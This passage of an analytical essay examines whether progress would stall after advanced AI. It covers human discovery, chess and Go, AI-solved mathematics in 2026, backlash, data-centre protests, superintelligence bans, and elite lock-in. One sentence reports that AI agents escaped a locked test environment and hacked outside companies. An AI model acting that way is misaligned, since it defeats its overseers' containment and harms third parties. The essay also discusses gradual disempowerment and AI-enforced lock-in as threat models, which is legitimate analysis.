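
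The example shows that being first in the universe matters little. It shows less about automation, because the alien told nobody on Earth, so patients still depended on Fleming. A machine that found the next penicillin would pass it on to hospitals, and a person who would have found it a year later would save no one. By Lederman's own standard, human discoverers would lose the most important thing Fleming had. He accepts this. He thinks that serving others, unlike discovery, is clearly good in itself, but that love, art and freely chosen projects could more than make up for losing that service. He also finds it narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it deprives someone of the chance to be a hero.

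The example also does not settle whether discovering is valuable for its own sake, because Fleming and the alien both made a discovery. A better test would keep the consequences equal. Suppose machines proved a theorem long ago. One person works out the proof alone and another reads it, and both understand the theorem equally well and get equal pleasure from it. Anyone who thinks the first person has something the second lacks must value discovering apart from joy, understanding and use.

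The philosopher Gwen Bradford argues in *Achievement* (2015) that an achievement is a difficult process that competently produces a result, and that it can be valuable because difficulty calls on a person's will and reason. The result does not have to be useful, and the person does not have to be the first to reach it. If she is right, Lederman dismissed the value of discovering too quickly, and machines would not eliminate that value, because people could still work out for themselves what machines had already discovered.

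That would not satisfy some people who now do research, including Lederman. He writes that he was trained to produce knowledge in a culture where "the prize goes for priority". He expects to grieve even if the world improves, and compares this to the loss of dialects in the Italian valley where his wife's family lives. Young people there no longer use their villages' own words for boiled, dried and seasoned chestnuts. People mourn the old way of life, but even the old do not want to return to a time when they could not be sure of a meal. Lederman expects later generations to manage well without his attachment to discovery. Mostly people who grew up before the transition would then feel grief like his.

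His deeper fear is that he would no longer be able to follow science. He says he is no star, but he understands enough of others' work to feel part of a common effort. Like the writer Douglas Hofstadter, he worries that even a gentle superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. The chance to contemplate scientific truths would be little comfort to people who could not understand them. How much people could follow would depend on how well machines explained their work and on whether people were willing to alter their own minds.

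### Research as a game

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits considered a world without practical needs. He defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could get the ball into the hole more efficiently by carrying it there, but accepts rules that forbid this because without them there would be no golf.

Suits argued that people in a utopia who lacked nothing would have only games left to play, but that they could take up the old occupations as games. One of his characters wants to go on doing science although computers already hold all the answers. He refuses to look them up, as a person solving a crossword refuses to look at the printed solution.

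Ordinary research isn't a game in this sense. Scientists accept obstacles because nature puts them there, and most would gladly take a quicker method. Research could become a game only if people agreed not to ask the machines and kept to this for the sake of the activity. Some mathematicians already avoid AI. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), of MIT's mathematics department, call them "AI-vegan mathematicians" in *Mathematics of the Future* and want the profession to respect their choice. But a person who avoids AI because they think it is harmful isn't playing a game in Suits's sense, because they aren't abstaining for the sake of the activity.

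Lederman takes up Suits's idea but calls such activities "artificial projects", since they include marathons and polar expeditions. Jason Polak, who commented on the essay, thought the comparison with sport fails because people watch the high jump to see a human jump, but want the finished product from intellectual work. Lederman answered that this describes what people value now, and that they might come to value intellectual work differently.

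### Chess, Go and hand calculation

Board games give some evidence on whether people can make that change. World chess champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, and within about a decade no human had a realistic chance against the best programs. Yet Lederman is right that people did not give up chess. Chess.com announced in December 2022 that it had passed 100 million registered members. Many of them joined because of pandemic lockdowns or the television series *The Queen's Gambit*, and many accounts are surely idle, so the figure shows only that computers' superiority did not drive people away, not that it made chess popular. Polak replied that computers have still damaged top-level chess, where preparation is now so technical that some players have turned to a version that shuffles the starting position.

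Go players had less time to adjust. In March 2016 Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his generation, lost four games out of five to AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind. He retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best human player there would still be "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also quarrelled with the Korean players' association, so AlphaGo may not have been his only reason. Most leading professionals kept playing and began to study with Go programs. Japan's leisure surveys show that the number of people playing Go fell steeply, but mostly before AlphaGo.

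Minkyu Shin and three colleagues, in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move, and compared it with the chance after the program's preferred move. The quality of play improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Novel moves, meaning ones that no earlier player on record had made in the same situation, became more frequent and more closely associated with good play.

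So superior machines did not make these players passive. But Shin and his colleagues measured novelty against earlier human games, and a move that was new to the record might be one that a player had learned from a program. The figures could mean that humans explore more because machines have shown them that the old conventions were wrong, but they fit almost as well with humans memorising moves that machines discovered.

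Calculation by hand had a very different fate. Lederman describes William Shanks, who in 1873 published 707 digits of π and got nearly 200 of them wrong. Shanks then spent years on a table of the reciprocals of prime numbers that a machine could have produced in a day by the 1940s. Few people took up long calculations as a hobby after that. There is still a Mental Calculation World Cup, but it attracts only a few dozen contestants.

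Chess survived because players and spectators wanted a contest between people, whereas the customers for tables of figures wanted correct figures. Governments and companies mostly pay for research for the same reason, to get correct results, so they would have little reason to keep paying humans to do it. Amateurs could continue, as most chess players do without pay. But two people can still play a chess game that nobody has played before, however strong the programs are, while amateur researchers would largely rediscover theorems and other results that machines had already found.

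### Cowen's surplus of meaning

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that worries about idle humans concern a very distant future. In a July 2026 talk at Google DeepMind, *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, he predicted that people would be "drenched in meaning" for a long time, to the point of exhaustion, because strong AI will force them to rebuild every institution, including companies, charities, universities and governments. Cowen called this the most ambitious task humanity has ever undertaken, and he expects it to take time because people are slow. The United States needed about forty years to make the best use of electricity. He expects AI to spread faster, but does not think a year or two will be enough.

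Cowen expects years of intense work followed by a long period of leisure. For now, AI raises the reward for working hard, since anyone who learns to use it early gets ahead of their competitors. At 64, he doubts he will live to see his share of the leisure unless AI extends his life.

He also says that many people would take part in discovery by gathering data that AI systems lack, and many others by running experiments or serving as subjects in them, because regulators would still want drugs tested on humans. This would keep people involved, but not in the way Lederman has in mind, since a volunteer in a drug trial contributes to a discovery without making it. Cowen concedes that the return to becoming an intellectual will fall, and that someone who offers only a proof will lose to the machines. He expects philosophers and artists to compete by putting more of their own lives into their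 work, because audiences care that a human made it.

Cowen may well be right about how long the transition will last, but that does not show that human effort would have a point afterwards. He also equates high stakes and being busy with meaning, and much of his evidence comes from his own life and from people who build or sell AI. The most durable part of his case concerns politics. He expects AI to debate better than people about where legitimate authority lies, but thinks people will insist on having the debate themselves. They would have good reason to, because a constitution that nobody had argued over or agreed to would arguably lack what makes a constitution binding, whereas it makes no difference to a patient whether a human helped invent a vaccine.

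### Mathematics in 2026

In 2026 mathematicians began to work in a field where machines make the major discoveries. The health researcher Pagel (2026) recalls in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that at the start of the year people had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its models had solved another. In October it released 377 results at once, most of them from a single prompt. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, made with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

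Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes Aaronson, who wrote after the September result that he never again expected to prove a theorem because someone needed him to. Two days after the announcement, Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up, told about 150 students and academics at Berkeley that their profession might not exist when they graduated. They were angry and kept interrupting him. IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research Field* (2026) reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, said this of the October release. He feared that it would discourage young people.

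On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists, including Duminil-Copin, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems in many fields, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. In their account, solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it required new ideas. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying those ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. They argued that companies that treat the problems as a benchmark collect the solutions and leave out the rest of this process. They warned that mass-producing "true/false" statements this way could destroy fertile ground, and that ideas conceived by AI would never become fully alive unless willing mathematicians developed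 them.

The record doesn't suggest that the medallists changed the goal after machines had reached the old one. William Thurston, himself a Fields medallist, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the job of mathematicians is to advance human understanding. Harris (2026) made the same point in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* in June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement.

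The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits the medallists' description closely. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Alpöge released no human-readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community certified within a day that the code proves the hypothesis, but their check does not explain why the hypothesis is true. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas, so for now the proof has given them a great deal to do.

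The British mathematician Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but would not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he says mathematicians range from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He did not want to tell the second group that their motives were wrong. If Gowers is right, machines that solve problems take away the main thing the second group wants, but they give the first group more to understand than ever.

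Gowers has also lost one of the main motivations for his own research. His group at Cambridge studied how humans find proofs, partly so that computers could learn to do it, but language models learned without the group's insights. He still thinks the question is interesting and worth pursuing. He also recalls that, at about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the case of cubes, unaware that Euler had settled that case more than two centuries earlier. He failed, but he discovered a rule about the differences between successive powers, and later understood that topic far better than if he had only been taught it. The rediscovery had real value, but the problem had attracted him partly because he believed nobody had solved it. It is hard to know how many children would happily spend hours on a problem if a phone could give them the answer.

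Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, made a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding has changed before. For instance, the classification of finite simple groups is spread over thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. A whole community of mathematicians may have to interpret what an AI system produces, and he did not think this was necessarily a fault.

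Mathematicians have so far adapted more than they have withdrawn. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share was 4 per cent in April, and that 6 per cent of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Volunteers have begun to correct and annotate OpenAI's October proofs, and the Simons Foundation has started a $15 million programme to help mathematicians adjust (Torres 2026, *Simons Foundation AI math initiative*). This looks rather like the rebuilding that Cowen predicted, but people with jobs and salaries would adapt anyway. The number of students who choose mathematics over the next several years will be a better guide to whether it has kept its appeal.

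### Credit

Much of the argument among mathematicians is about who deserves credit, and the answer affects whether people will go on taking part. Stent, for example, did science largely to have something to tell his colleagues. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI announced that its models had solved the September problem, while Alpöge released the Riemann proof under his own name, as work he had done with Claude. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that AI systems cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute. This is a sensible rule about accountability, but it leaves open whether the human who typed the prompt has achieved much.

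Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes a severe answer to that second question. Evaluators should subtract everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and give credit only for what remains, such as choosing the problem or creating a new concept. As the tools improve, less will remain. A mathematician who proved theorems in Suits's spirit, without assistance and for the sake of the difficulty, would get no credit. Etingof and Gerovitch would rather move the profession away from what they call its "ownership culture", which emphasizes priority and publication records. They want departments to judge people by the understanding they show in talks, discussion and teaching. Priority would then matter less, and so would the scarcity that worried Lederman.

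Suits himself was not confident that people would settle for games. Near the end of *The Grasshopper*, the title character has a vision of how his utopia collapses. The people who build and investigate for pleasure decide that a life of mere games is scarcely worth living. They persuade themselves that long-solved scientific problems need solving again, then persuade everyone else that computers are the enemies of humanity. Finally they ban the machines, and eventually they forget that their work was ever a game. In this story, the loss of purpose causes a backlash that deprives people of what the machines could do.

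No mathematician quoted here has asked for anything of the kind, and the 25 medallists wrote that AI could enhance real mathematical study. But the temptation exists, and the Oxford mathematician András Juhász warns against a mild form of it in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He admits that he fears for his own job, but argues that mathematicians should preserve the human ability to explore and understand their subject, and should not keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

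## The view that people would turn against technology

On this view, the transition would leave so many people poorer, disgusted or bewildered that they would reject technology and stop it from advancing. The mathematicians who object to AI have mostly asked for better habits and fairer credit, but people who had lost more than a research problem might want to get rid of the machines altogether.

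Today people usually reject technologies one at a time. Someone who campaigns against nuclear power may still take antibiotics and own a telephone. The best reason to expect broader opposition after a singularity is that nearly all new technology would then have a single source. If AI systems did most research, new medicines, crops and weapons would all come from them, and perhaps from the same few companies. People who distrusted AI would have a reason to distrust everything it invented, and the surest way to hold back any of these inventions would be to stop AI from doing research. A movement that began by opposing AI could therefore end progress in general, including in fields its members had nothing against, such as medicine.

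A movement against technology would need a motive that outlasted the transition. People might be motivated by what they had lost, by moral disgust, or by the pace of change.

### Loss of income and standing

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), explains much resistance to innovation as self-defence. A new technique nearly always makes somebody worse off, such as a worker whose skill it replaces. If the technique is cheaper, that worker can't compete in the market, so turns to politics, guild rules or violence. Losers often organise more easily than winners because each loser may lose a lot, while each customer gains only a little.

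Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that workers have fought machines that replaced them, as the Luddites did, and have mostly welcomed machines that made them more productive and raised their wages. An AI that could do every job would be the worst case, because workers could not move into new and better jobs.

But people hurt by automation do not always blame it. Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found in *Political Machinery* (2018) that Donald Trump gained more support in 2016 in parts of the United States where industry had adopted more robots. Trump had campaigned against imports and immigration and said little about robots.

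This mechanism would work after the transition only if people still had something to gain by resisting. Once their jobs had gone, a ban on further invention would not bring them back. To get them back, people would have to switch off existing machines, which by then would be growing their food. Compensation would also be cheap. If output grew a hundredfold, 1 per cent of it would equal everything the economy produces today. Most people might accept such a payment if they could be sure it would continue. But they could not be sure without a way to enforce it, which gives them a reason to resist early, while they still have some bargaining power.

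Money makes up for lost income better than for lost standing. The students who interrupted Ken Ono at Berkeley were angry about careers they had not yet started. But standing depends partly on comparison with other people, and machines that outdid everyone would leave many of those comparisons unchanged. Resentment would probably last longer if a few people, such as the machines' owners, kept a status that everyone else had lost.

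### Moral stigma

In a 2023 essay, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that moral disgust could slow AI more than formal regulation could. He expected AI to put many people out of work, to produce sexual products that most people find repulsive, and to help terrorists and stalkers kill. He argued that people tend to see harmful things as evil and anyone associated with them as tainted, so researchers would lose friends and marriages, investors would sell their shares, and suppliers, from chip makers to caterers, would refuse to deal with AI companies. Legislators could easily pass bans, as they did with chemical weapons after the First World War. Ordinary people would report offenders, so governments would not need to watch every computer.

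Miller had a peaceful movement in mind, and his forecast was about whether human-level AI would arrive by 2043, not how people would feel afterwards. By late 2026, AI researchers had not become outcasts on anything like the scale he described. That July, more than a thousand people signed a public letter that identified them as employees of the leading AI companies.

After the transition, most of the people Miller expected stigma to influence would no longer be needed. Machines would do the research, and they would not depend on spouses or caterers. Disgust would have to influence those still in control, such as owners and legislators, or deter enough buyers to matter. Alternatively, the AI systems might share the disgust, since developers train them on human writing and try to give them human values.

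The disgust would also have to persist once people saw the benefits. Many people condemned in vitro fertilisation around the time of the first birth in 1978, but much of the opposition faded as more couples had children this way. Human cloning has remained taboo, but few people have ever had a use for it. A cure for cancer would be much more like in vitro fertilisation because many people would want it, even if they hated the machine that designed it.

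### Change that outruns adaptation

The sociologist William Ogburn argued in *Social Change* (1922) that laws and customs lag behind inventions. Factory machines, for example, injured American workers for decades before the states passed adequate compensation laws. The writer Alvin Toffler similarly argued in *Future Shock* (1970) that too much change in too short a time would disorient individuals, and that some would respond by denying the change or longing for the past.

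In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that societies need time to develop "cultural antibodies" to new dangers. People took decades to become wary of mass spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction. AI could produce subtler versions of these dangers faster than people learn to recognise them.

Of the three motives, this one applies most directly to technology in general, since people who feel overwhelmed have a reason to oppose almost anything new. Toffler's fears look exaggerated so far, because people have mostly been eager to buy the computers and smartphones that appeared after he wrote. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of progress in a decade, which would be like going from the world of 1926 to the world of 2026 in ten years.

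Change would turn people against technology after the transition only if it kept reaching their daily lives and they could not avoid it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would disturb few people outside mathematics. Amish communities decide which technologies to accept, and they do not need to stop anyone else from using the rest. Kulveit and colleagues think opting out of AI may become harder than this, because people who avoid it could lose touch with others once most conversation and entertainment depend on it.

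If people felt overwhelmed by technological change, the obvious remedy would be to slow it down. They would have reason to demand a delay, but less reason to extend it once they had caught up, so a permanent halt would need some other motive as well.

### Erewhon and Dune

Novelists have imagined a general rejection of technology. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), the authorities of a remote country confiscate a traveller's watch. Four centuries earlier, the country had more advanced machines than Victorian Britain. Then a professor published a book arguing that machines were evolving much faster than animals ever had, and that people would end up as their servants. He feared what machines were becoming, not any existing machine. After a civil war that reportedly halved the population, the winners destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years. They chose that cutoff after years of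 argument over whether to save a kind of mangle that washerwomen used, which was destroyed with the rest.

Butler was writing satire, but the argument over the mangle illustrates a real difficulty. If the danger is what development leads to, a harmless machine may be as suspect as a harmful one, and any cutoff is arbitrary.

Frank Herbert imagined a narrower backlash in *Dune* (1965). About ten thousand years before the story, people destroyed their computers and thinking machines in a crusade called the Butlerian Jihad. They then made it a religious offence to build a machine "in the likeness of a human mind". One character explains that people had handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but that this let other men with machines enslave them. She objects at least as much to who controlled the machines as to the machines themselves.

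Herbert's characters keep their starships and nuclear weapons, and they train human specialists to do the work of computers. Yet their society has changed very little in thousands of years. That is roughly what one would expect if people banned the machines that did the research. But Herbert also gave them an emperor and a guild with a monopoly on space travel, either of which might have slowed change.

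### Local opposition to data centres

The largest organised opposition to AI so far has been to data centres. Stan (2026) reports in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* that the number of groups fighting data centres in the United States had doubled to 833, and that they blocked or delayed the 75 projects in the first three months of 2026. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives lower figures for the next quarter, with 45 projects worth $68 billion.

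Shah (2026), in *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S*, reports that protesters held 142 demonstrations in 42 states on 18 July. Four days earlier, the governor of New York had ordered the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, very large facilities that companies often use for AI. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, found other states hesitant to follow. Local governments were less hesitant. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) counts both outright bans and temporary pauses.

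On 3 November, data centres featured in 41 local ballot measures. Voters chose restrictions or bans in all but one, according to Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected additional reviews of industrial developments.

The voters worried about electricity and water, noise, and the land the buildings take up, and their reasons had little to do with progress as such. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, while Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control and the speed of expansion. The measures fit these explanations. Four Ohio communities banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and a Wisconsin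 measure requires voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million, whatever its purpose.

Shah describes a woman in Coweta County, Georgia, who started a Facebook group after learning that a developer wanted to build a data centre of more than 4.9 million square feet behind her house. More than 8,000 people joined. She had moved there partly to escape a distribution centre near her previous home, so she would presumably have objected to another warehouse too.

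These votes may still express a wider dislike of AI, since people rarely get to vote on AI itself. Some of the July demonstrators were protesting against AI in general. Reason's *Midterms 2026* (2026) reports that voters also rejected automated licence plate readers in November, which suggests that some object to surveillance as well as to large buildings. But many of the local complaints could disappear after a successful transition if electricity became cheap and the computers were somewhere remote.

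### Bans, pauses and pacing

National and international campaigns have focused more on AI itself. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covers a statement that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised in October 2025. More than 50,000 people signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The signatories called for a ban on superintelligence until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably and strong public support.

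Many signatories were enthusiastic about other kinds of AI. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who wanted people to develop powerful tools rapidly to cure diseases. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal only demanded adequate safety measures and was not even a moratorium in the usual sense.

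In March 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal moratorium on AI data centres. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published by Sanders's Senate office, it would last until safeguards ensured that AI was safe, workers shared in the gains, and data centres did not raise electricity prices or damage the environment. The bill combines objections about safety and ownership with one about speed. Its stated purpose of giving democracy "a chance to catch up" is close to Ogburn's argument that laws lag behind technology.

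Bernie Sanders went further in September, when his Senate office announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people in most cognitive tasks or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and would end once a new federal department had its staff and rules in place.

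This bill comes closest to opposing progress, because its ban on superintelligence would stand regardless of any evidence of safety. It would forbid the machine that Good expected to do humanity's inventing. But it would leave human research alone and allow companies to build other advanced AI under licence, so science would continue at closer to its old speed. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the British government declined to support a similar proposal.

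Employees of the AI companies themselves made a much milder request in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) puts the number of signatories at 1,324, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The letter was published a week after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists this among several events leading up to the letter.

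In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford, a policy expert who had talked to many of them, says in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that they do not want a pause, only the ability to have one later. No company can easily slow down alone without losing ground to less cautious rivals. OpenAI's endorsement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, links the letter to the company's mission of making sure that AI benefits everyone.

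If the transition went well, it would meet many of these campaigners' demands, because people would have built superintelligence safely and shared what it produced. Those who object to anyone holding so much power would still have a grievance, as would those who think machines should never surpass people, even safely.

### Whether hostile people could stop anything

People who oppose a technology can stop it only if they have some power over those who want it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they need people's participation. Companies need workers, who can strike. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI replaced all of these people, strikes would do employers little harm, and a government could put down a protest without any person's cooperation. With better surveillance, it might even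 prevent the protest. Elections could continue, but politicians would increasingly depend on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and even to tell them what the law was.

A backlash could also come too late. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Many people might therefore see no urgent reason to resist until they were about to lose the power to do so.

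One reply is that people can vote whether or not they earn a wage. Retired people earn none, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. An unemployed voter had as much say as an electrician on the November ballot measures. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and American governments still need their citizens' taxes and labour, so neither example shows what would happen to a whole population whose taxes and labour nobody needed.

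Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. The evidence from these states is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Other political scientists disagree. The comparison is also imperfect, because even the richest oil state still needs human police.

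The law can also protect people who have no economic power. People without jobs can still sue, and a lawsuit can delay a project worth billions. Residents of Coweta County are fighting a data centre in court after the county board approved it by three votes to two. But legislatures can change the law, and companies that grow rich from AI would have more money to lobby them. If machines also drafted and interpreted the laws, people might need a machine's help to use the courts.

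People can commit sabotage even if they have no jobs and are in the minority. In 2013, unidentified gunmen disabled 17 transformers at an electrical substation near San Jose, California, causing about $15 million of damage. The utility rerouted power, avoided a major blackout and had the substation working again within a month. A small group can damage machines much more easily than it can stop everyone else from repairing them, and automated guards would make it harder to damage them in the first place.

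*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If people stopped or slowed that progress while employers and governments still needed them, they might never lose their bargaining power. The bills of 2026 are attempts to act at that stage. A ban that came too late to prevent the transition would be harder to maintain, because enforcement would depend on machines, or on officials who no longer needed the public.

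Developers could try to build machines that refused to help a government ignore an election or a court. That would give people some protection even if nobody needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would be enough, because competition between companies and between states could still move society away from what people wanted, even if every machine followed its instructions.

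## The view that groups opposed to change would come to dominate

Technology could also stop advancing without most people turning against it. A few people who gain from keeping things as they are might hold enough power to prevent change, which would be easier if, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the public had lost its power to resist. Or the groups that care least about invention might have the most children, a route that would work even in a democracy.

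### Why the rich might stay rich

In a 2024 essay, the pseudonymous writer L Rudolf L argued that full automation could make society permanently static. He starts from the claim that talent is hard to buy today. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX and had billions of dollars to spend, yet SpaceX has been far more successful. Rich people who want results must find talented people, but it is hard to recognise a talent one doesn't have. Talented people are also rare, and many care more about their own projects than about pay. Outsiders can therefore beat richer competitors, as the Wright brothers, who owned a bicycle shop, did when they built a working aeroplane before the well-funded Samuel Langley could.

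AI that could do all human work would remove this opening. Anyone with enough computers could run many copies of the best researcher or manager, and an investor could run hundreds of start-ups without any founders. People without capital might live comfortably on a public income, but they could no longer work their way to the top. L Rudolf L does not expect governments to redistribute great fortunes by choice. He cites the historian Walter Scheidel, who found that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and plague. Even in L Rudolf L's best case, the future resembles a much richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil, where families owe their standing to what an ancestor did before AI replaced human work.

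*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds a mathematical reason why an early lead might grow. Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy that is one year ahead of an otherwise identical rival stays larger by the same ratio. If the growth rate keeps rising, the ratio increases. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy example, the follower produces e^(t²) at time t, and the leader, one unit of time ahead, produces e^((t+1)²). The leader's output is larger by a factor of e^(2t+1), which is about 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2. A follower that could copy or steal the leader's technology would fall less far behind.

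These arguments are about who stays at the top of society. The same people can stay there while technology advances quickly. Entrenchment stops progress only if they have a reason to stop it, and they may instead want their machines to keep inventing things for them.

### When rulers block inventions

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) describes why rulers might oppose a new technology. The technology makes their country richer, and they can tax the gains. But it may also create new fortunes and new rivals, weakening the advantage that keeps the rulers in office. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the "political replacement effect". Rulers who expect to lose office have little use for the extra tax revenue because their successors will collect it.

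As a simplified example, suppose that a ruler with no advantage over challengers has a 50 per cent chance of staying in power, and that each point of advantage adds one percentage point, up to 100 per cent. A ruler who stays in power collects 100 units of revenue. A new technology would raise that revenue to 120 units but halve the ruler's advantage.

| Ruler's advantage | Chance of staying, without / with technology | Expected revenue, without / with technology | Choice |
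|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% / 50% | 50 / 60 | Accept |
| 50 points | 100% / 75% | 100 / 90 | Block |
| 100 points | 100% / 100% | 100 / 120 | Accept |

With these invented numbers, rulers block the technology if their advantage is between 25 and about 67 points. A ruler who faces strong competition has almost no advantage to lose, and a very secure ruler can lose half of theirs and still be safe. So Acemoglu and Robinson expect elites to block development mainly when competition is limited but their power is still under threat. They thought this was why the landed aristocracies of Russia and Austria-Hungary held back industry in the nineteenth century.

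The model fits poorly with the view that entrenched owners of AI would halt progress. A ruler with a loyal robot army would be about as secure as any ruler in history, and should therefore welcome inventions. Those in power would be most likely to block inventions during the transition, when automation had begun to threaten them but had not yet made them safe, and they could lift the ban later.

However, the model assumes that rulers want more revenue. If Jones is right about how quickly additional consumption loses its value, a ruler who already had a hundred times today's wealth would gain very little from more. Suppose that the technology in the example made staying in power worth 101 instead of 120. A perfectly secure ruler would then refuse it if it brought more than about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. Such a ruler would still want medicine, which is a reason to expect them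 to block only some technologies. They would block weapons research and anything that might help a rival first.

### How AI could make lock-in last

In the past, a ruler who banned research could not keep the ban in place long after dying. Successors disagreed, and soldiers and officials could change sides. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could remove these sources of change. Computers can store a detailed statement of someone's values, or perhaps a whole mind, and preserve it by correcting copying errors. AI systems that shared those values could apply them to new situations. If an institution built this way also had overwhelming economic and military power, the three thought it could last for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

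In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes how this might work. Decision-makers write a constitution, build an AI whose goal is to enforce it, and give the AI the power to do so. They store copies in several places in case someone destroys one. The AI systems that do the daily work need to learn, so their goals might drift. To prevent this, the institution periodically reloads the original AI, which checks that its successors still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle disputes about the American constitution.

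He also expects people to be able to live indefinitely, choose the values of their children and machines, and alter their own minds in ways that rule out later doubt. He and Moorhouse suggest that two states could bind their automated armies to a treaty that would stay in force even if both came to regret it. Such a treaty could forbid research, which would largely resolve two of Bostrom's difficulties, because the decision to stop would bind everyone who mattered and would last.

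None of these methods favours stagnation in particular, and a constitution that required research would be just as durable. But a regime that wants to last has reason to worry about technology, because inventions have often destabilised the people in power. MacAskill points out that this threat would disappear at technological maturity. A regime could therefore protect itself from future inventions either by forbidding them or by making all of them first. Making them first would be much safer if the regime had rivals it could not control.

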